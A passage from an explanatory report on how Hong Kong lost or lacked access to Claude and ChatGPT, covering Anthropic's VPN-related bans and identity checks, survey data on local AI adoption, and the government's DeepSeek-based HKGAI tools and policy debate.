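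These accusations are a good reason to pursue companies that run thousands of accounts, but a weaker reason to ban a Hong Kong designer with a single subscription. However, the designer and the company may use the same kind of VPN, and Anthropic's location rule bars both from using Claude.

### Bans in Hong Kong and identity checks

Around 1 October 2026, Claude users in Hong Kong began reporting a wave of bans. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026) linked the bans to VPNs, which people in the city use heavily to reach Claude, and warned Russian users to prepare. *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN* (Jin, 2026) reported that by 3 October users in Russia were also reporting bans, and that Anthropic had not announced a policy change.

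Черкесова suggested that Anthropic might be enforcing its regional limits more strictly. This is plausible, since anyone using Claude from Hong Kong was already breaking the location rule and Anthropic needed no new rule to ban them. But the evidence for the wave of bans comes largely from users' own reports, which don't show how large it was or how Anthropic chose whom to ban.

Identity checks are harder to evade than geoblocking because a VPN does not change a user's identity documents. Anthropic asks some users for an identity document and a selfie scan, citing security and compliance, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that at the end of October, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their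 identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

Some users with Chinese passports said their accounts were closed after verification, while others could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic does not ban everyone with a Chinese passport. Some of those who lost accounts may have connected from an unsupported region earlier or broken another rule.

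Under the policy that took effect on 12 November, connecting from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check. The policy's limits on location and ownership formally changed little for Hong Kong. The October bans came before the policy took effect, so it cannot have caused them.

A passport is poor evidence of where someone lives. Many people from Hong Kong have moved to Britain, Canada or Australia and still hold Hong Kong passports, which are a type of Chinese passport. As EconoTimes describes the rules, they should be eligible if they live in a supported country and do not work for a company under Hong Kong or mainland control. If Anthropic did treat the New Zealand subscriber's Russian passport as a sign of location, it could make the same mistake with these emigrants.

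### The scale of the bans

Customers whom Anthropic later found in breach of its usage policy or commercial terms brought in about 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 袁 attributes this figure to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, and calculates that it equals US$1.65 billion to US$2.31 billion of roughly US$33 billion. The figure covers customers worldwide and every kind of breach. 袁 infers that Chinese users contributed a considerable part of it, but it does not show how much came from Hong Kong.

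The revenue is mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives. Giving up customers worth this much suggests that the company takes its stated reasons for enforcement seriously. But it earned the revenue before it found the breaches, and 袁 notes that Claude had recently gained Chinese-language interfaces and a payment option for UnionPay, the Chinese card network. Some users joked that Anthropic was luring them in to ban them. The traditional Chinese interface also serves Taiwan, where Claude is available, so it need not be a sign of mixed intentions.

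袁 also reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts worldwide in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and 42,000 (about one in nine) succeeded, so Anthropic does ban some people wrongly. The overall error rate can't be calculated from the appeals, because they equal only about 3.5 per cent of the bans. Operators of fraudulent accounts have little reason to appeal, and some genuine users probably give up or open a new account.

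One mainland user whom 袁 describes had kept a Claude account for more than a year, at first writing only in English to avoid attention. Anthropic eventually closed it, saying the user appeared to be under 18. The user said a ban for being Chinese would have been easier to accept. Other users trade theories about which time zone, language setting or internet address keeps an account safe, and one reported losing a new account within a minute.

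Someone who used Claude in Hong Kong has weak grounds for an appeal, even if they paid for a subscription and did nothing harmful with it, because the location rule makes no exception for harmless use. The New Zealand subscriber has a better case, but would need to know what Anthropic thought the breach was to argue it.

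## What the restrictions did to AI use and policy in Hong Kong

Most office workers in Hong Kong were using AI before Google, OpenAI or Anthropic officially opened a chatbot to the general public there. McKinsey's *AI usage among white-collar workers and students in Hong Kong* presented a survey of 4,521 professionals and students on 11 February 2026, about a month before Google opened Gemini. About 70 per cent of white-collar workers had adopted AI tools, and 88 per cent said they had become more productive. But fewer than 25 per cent used AI across a complete workflow, and only 14 per cent of executives used it frequently.

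HKUST found a similar figure in its own workplace study, in which 72.7 per cent of respondents used AI at work daily or weekly, against a global average of 31 per cent. Nearly half of the respondents worked in finance, information technology, construction and engineering, accounting or healthcare, which may have raised the Hong Kong figure. Singapore would be a better comparison than the world average, because it is also a rich Asian financial centre but both OpenAI and Anthropic serve it. Researchers would need to ask similar workers in both cities the same questions for the comparison to work.

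Figures for organisations vary much more. The privacy commissioner found AI in use at 95 per cent of the organisations it checked in 2026, up from 80 per cent in 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data Completes Its 2026 AI Compliance* (2026). In June, HKFP's *Over 90% of Hong Kong organisations use AI tools* (2026) reported a similar share for companies, schools and charities. But in a survey of more than 340 small and medium-sized firms that Dah Sing Bank commissioned in May, only 23 per cent had built AI into their work and about 45 per cent had not adopted it, according to Marketing-Interactive.

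These results can all be right, because a company where three people draft emails with a chatbot uses AI, but its owner may not count that as having adopted it. The accounting firm KPMG looked at wide adoption, which it expected 24 per cent of companies to reach in 2026, three times the share a year earlier (Liu, 2026, *24% of Hong Kong firms to widely adopt AI*). Not every survey shows more employers allowing AI. The Standard's *Over 73pc HK employers embrace AI in workplace survey* described a poll of 115 companies, apparently from 2025, in which 73 per cent let staff use AI, down from 77 per cent the year before.

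None of these surveys separates the effect of the restrictions from other causes. The small firms in the Dah Sing survey named a lack of technical expertise as their main obstacle, but restricted access adds to that obstacle by increasing the expertise a firm needs. A shop in Singapore can sign up for ChatGPT with a credit card, while a shop in Hong Kong that wants to follow the rules has to find a developer to build something on Azure.

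The government will not have better data soon. When a legislator asked in July 2026 how much AI the city used, officials replied that they had no statistics because usage is spread across many suppliers' platforms (Hong Kong government's *LCQ8*). The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *The Implications of Digitalisation Adoption for Hong Kong Non-Financial Corporates* (2025) also cautioned that it might be too early to assess how the latest technologies had affected the firms adopting them. The effect of lacking particular chatbots would be even harder to measure.

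### What banks and start-ups lost

The Financial Times warned that losing access to the most advanced models threatened Hong Kong's revival as an international financial centre, particularly because other places were quickly adopting them for coding. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) quoted the warning in June, after Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan had removed Claude. The concern is plausible, but it is a newspaper's judgement rather than a bank's account of slower projects or lost business. Goldman's Hong Kong staff kept ChatGPT and Gemini, so the bank lost only whatever advantage Claude had over those two.

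The evidence on start-ups is mostly second-hand. In December 2024 the legislator Dominic Lee cited views that local enterprises struggled to apply AI because of geographical restrictions and a shortage of funds. The innovation minister, Sun Dong, replied that there were more than 800 AI-related companies at the Science Park and Cyberport, the city's two main technology parks (Hong Kong government's *LCQ5*). By June 2026 there were nearly 1,000, according to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau's *Work on Promoting Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem Development and the “AI for All* (2026).

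OpenAI's API block clearly did not drive companies out of the technology parks en masse. But the number of companies does not show how many had to rewrite their products or pay more for a model, and the government was spending heavily to attract AI firms over the same period.

### A "Hong Kong version of ChatGPT"

In July 2024, days after OpenAI's block, Sun announced that government departments would use what he called the "Hong Kong version of ChatGPT", the South China Morning Post reported. His bureau was already testing the tool, which helps civil servants write documents. The Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Centre (HKGAI), a government-funded group of university teams led by HKUST, built it. The government set up the centre in October 2023, so the project was not a response to the block, though ChatGPT was already unavailable in the city by then.

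Sun told a radio programme that the government had to start the work because Hong Kong could hardly expect companies such as Microsoft and Google to subsidise it, according to ABC News. This explains why taxpayers paid for a local model, but not why the city needed one when Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models there. Confidentiality is a better reason, because official guidance since February 2026 has forbidden civil servants to enter confidential or personal data into external or public AI platforms. They could not use ChatGPT for such work even if OpenAI made it available in Hong Kong.

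HKGAI said at first that it had developed the underlying model independently. In February 2025 it switched to HKGAI V1, which it made by fine-tuning a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or training it further on chosen material. HKGAI adjusted all of the model's weights (its internal numerical values) instead of a small part of them. In June 2026 Daniel Cheung, the acting commissioner for digital policy, called HKGAI's model "proprietary" (Cheung (2026), in *Speech by the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy, Mr Daniel Cheung, JP*). The description may fit the finished product, but it is misleading about how independent the city is.

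The tool, now called HKPilot, drafts, translates and summarises documents. More than 40 bureaux and departments were testing it by December 2024, and two months later Sun said more than 70 would use the DeepSeek version, according to Liu in *Hong Kong government to use local ChatGPT-style AI tool powered by DeepSeek*. Wong reports in *1823 hotline handled 755M cases last year with AI assistance* that more than 12,000 government employees used it in 2025.

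It is not known whether HKPilot saves money. The Hong Kong government had no information on savings or efficiency gains from the pilot, according to its *LCQ7*. In April 2025 it estimated HKGAI's research and operating costs at about HK$235 million (some US$30 million), but that figure covers all of the centre's work.

Since July 2026, HKGAI's document tools have run on the government's private cloud, where they also draft minutes, search files and help departments handle confidential material. The Digital Policy Office, which runs the government's technology services, described this setup in August but did not name the base model or give a new count of users. It also planned to pilot AI agents for repetitive administrative work by the end of the year.

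### HKChat and the turn to Chinese models

HKGAI released a public chatbot, HKChat, in November 2025. It works in Cantonese and specialises in local matters such as bus arrivals, weather and regulations. About 90,000 people joined within a week, and the app topped the free chart in Apple's Hong Kong app store, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025).

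HKChat had more than 720,000 users by May 2026, according to the Digital Policy Office (2026), and nearly 750,000 registered users according to a launch notice republished by Finet in June. That is about one account for every ten residents, presumably including people who tried it once and never returned. Growth seems to have slowed sharply, since the two figures differ by less than 30,000 and HKChat gained three times that many users in its first week.

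HKChat now runs on HKGAI V3, which the centre launched in June. V3 builds on DeepSeek V4 and can run on Chinese chips, according to Shen's *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips*. That could make Hong Kong less dependent on American hardware as well as American models. HKGAI also reported that an agent built on V3 had worked for up to 28 hours without interruption to produce a research report, though the running time is little indication of the report's quality.

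DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which suits a city that American companies may refuse to serve. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run and modify the model on their own computers, and DeepSeek cannot switch that copy off. Hong Kong still depends on DeepSeek for future versions.

The political effect is harder to establish. Chinese AI models must follow Beijing's censorship rules, as ABC News noted. A model fine-tuned from one of them may inherit its refusals or its slant on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, although further training can remove refusals as well as add them. The government told legislators in April 2025 that HKGAI had optimised its model for Hong Kong's culture, language and "safety", but did not say whether safety covered political content.

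The legal risk that Charles Mok described for American companies applies at least as much to HKGAI, a publicly funded centre whose staff live under the national security law. HKChat might therefore avoid questions about independence or the 2019 protests whatever model it used. Asking HKChat, DeepSeek and Gemini the same questions in Cantonese, English and Mandarin would be a better way to judge HKChat than guessing from its base model.

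Some universities have added Chinese models while keeping American ones. HKUST was the first to offer HKGAI V1, which only civil servants could try before then. Since July 2026, HKU has offered the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM on the same platform as GPT and Gemini. HKU's users can choose the best model for each task, as can many organisations with an Azure contract. Ordinary residents who follow the companies' terms can use Gemini, HKChat and the Chinese chatbots, but not ChatGPT or Claude.

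### Whether the government asked for access

Legislators have asked the government at least twice about approaching OpenAI. In May 2023 Yung Hoi-yan asked whether the government would seek access to ChatGPT. Officials replied that people could already reach the chatbot through "alternative channels", such as third-party apps or OpenAI's business partners, and that the government respected companies' launch strategies (Hong Kong government's *LCQ19*). Officials were in effect accepting third-party apps, some of which may have been breaking OpenAI's terms.

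In December 2024, Dominic Lee asked more directly whether the government had discussed lifting the API restriction with OpenAI and, if not, why not. Sun said Hong Kong was a free market that welcomed businesses from around the world, including ChatGPT, and that the government respected their commercial arrangements. He did not mention any talks or give a reason for not holding them. The government may have approached OpenAI privately, but if it had, Sun could easily have taken credit for it in his answer.

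Access to foreign models then seems to have faded from the legislature's agenda. On 1 June, a month after news broke that Goldman had removed Claude, the Legislative Council's *Background brief on the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) summarised members' concerns. These included computing power, electricity, training and deepfakes, but not access to foreign models.

In his Policy Address on 16 September, the city's leader, John Lee, promised more than 200 AI courses and activities by early 2028, support for small firms and work on seven areas of AI risk, according to Hong Kong's Information Services Department's *普及人工智能 建設國際創科中心* (2026). He also said suppliers would have to declare that AI products they sell to the government meet its requirements (Information Services Department, *人工智能發展與治理並重*, 2026). The AI measures the government highlighted did not include trying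 to bring in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Local tools, American access or Chinese models

The best argument for the government's approach is control, because a foreign supplier can change its terms overnight but cannot remove a model from the government's own cloud. Departments may still buy AI from local, mainland or overseas suppliers.

Much of the money, however, goes to a different problem from the one ChatGPT and Claude users have. A HK$3 billion scheme subsidises time on Cyberport's supercomputer, and by June it had approved nearly HK$1.4 billion for more than 30 projects. The government promised in the Policy Address to add funds, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Hong Kong's 2026 Policy Address* (2026). Yet Sun told legislators in 2024 that ordinary enterprises were unlikely to need that much computing power or to use the resulting models directly. A planned HK$300 million programme would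 help small firms use ready-made AI and cybersecurity products, which is closer to what the Dah Sing respondents said they lacked.

The businessman Bernard Chan wants the city to secure access to the technologies shaping global finance. In July, he argued in *Hong Kong must wake up to the cold hard geopolitics of AI* (Chan, 2026) that Hong Kong's position weakens if bankers in Singapore or New York keep a tool that their Hong Kong colleagues lose. This holds even if a Chinese model is just as good. An international bank wants its offices to share code and working methods, so an office that cannot use the common tool is an awkward place to put a team. The evidence so far is limited to two banks that removed one supplier's models, and neither is known to have moved jobs as a result.

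Alex Lo, a South China Morning Post columnist, expects the cut-offs to help China's AI industry. Lo thinks most foreigners who lose American models will switch to Chinese ones that are "good enough" and cost a fraction as much. Lo wrote during June's short-lived US export order, but Hong Kong's exclusion from Claude has lasted. The city's turn to DeepSeek only partly supports the argument. HKGAI adopted DeepSeek in February 2025, shortly after it had impressed the industry and more than a year before the banks lost Claude. OpenAI's block may have encouraged that choice, but DeepSeek was attractive anyway because it was cheap, capable and available for anyone to download.

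In *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling*, Tong (2026) proposes a more hopeful role for the city as a bridge between diverging American and Chinese AI systems. The government also often describes Hong Kong as a link between the mainland and the world. But that role requires access to both countries' systems, and firms in Hong Kong can buy American models only where a supplier permits it.

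These writers and officials disagree about who is responsible for the exclusion. Sun treated it as a commercial decision. Lo wrote that Anthropic's terms reflect Washington's restrictions on China, while Mok pointed to the legal risk that Beijing's security law creates for the companies. The answer affects what Hong Kong could do, because the city could try to persuade a company but has little influence over Washington and cannot repeal a law that Beijing imposed. Google's decision to open Gemini suggests that persuasion is at least worth trying.

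A bank could also test how far Chinese models can replace Claude for its own purposes by running the same coding tasks on each. The result would not settle the argument between Chan and the government, which is mainly about priorities. Chan puts parity with other financial centres first, while officials emphasise local capacity and alignment with China's national AI plan, and appear willing to let companies decide whom they serve. The two aims are compatible, since the government can fund HKGAI and still ask OpenAI and Anthropic what it would take to add Hong Kong to their lists of supported locations.
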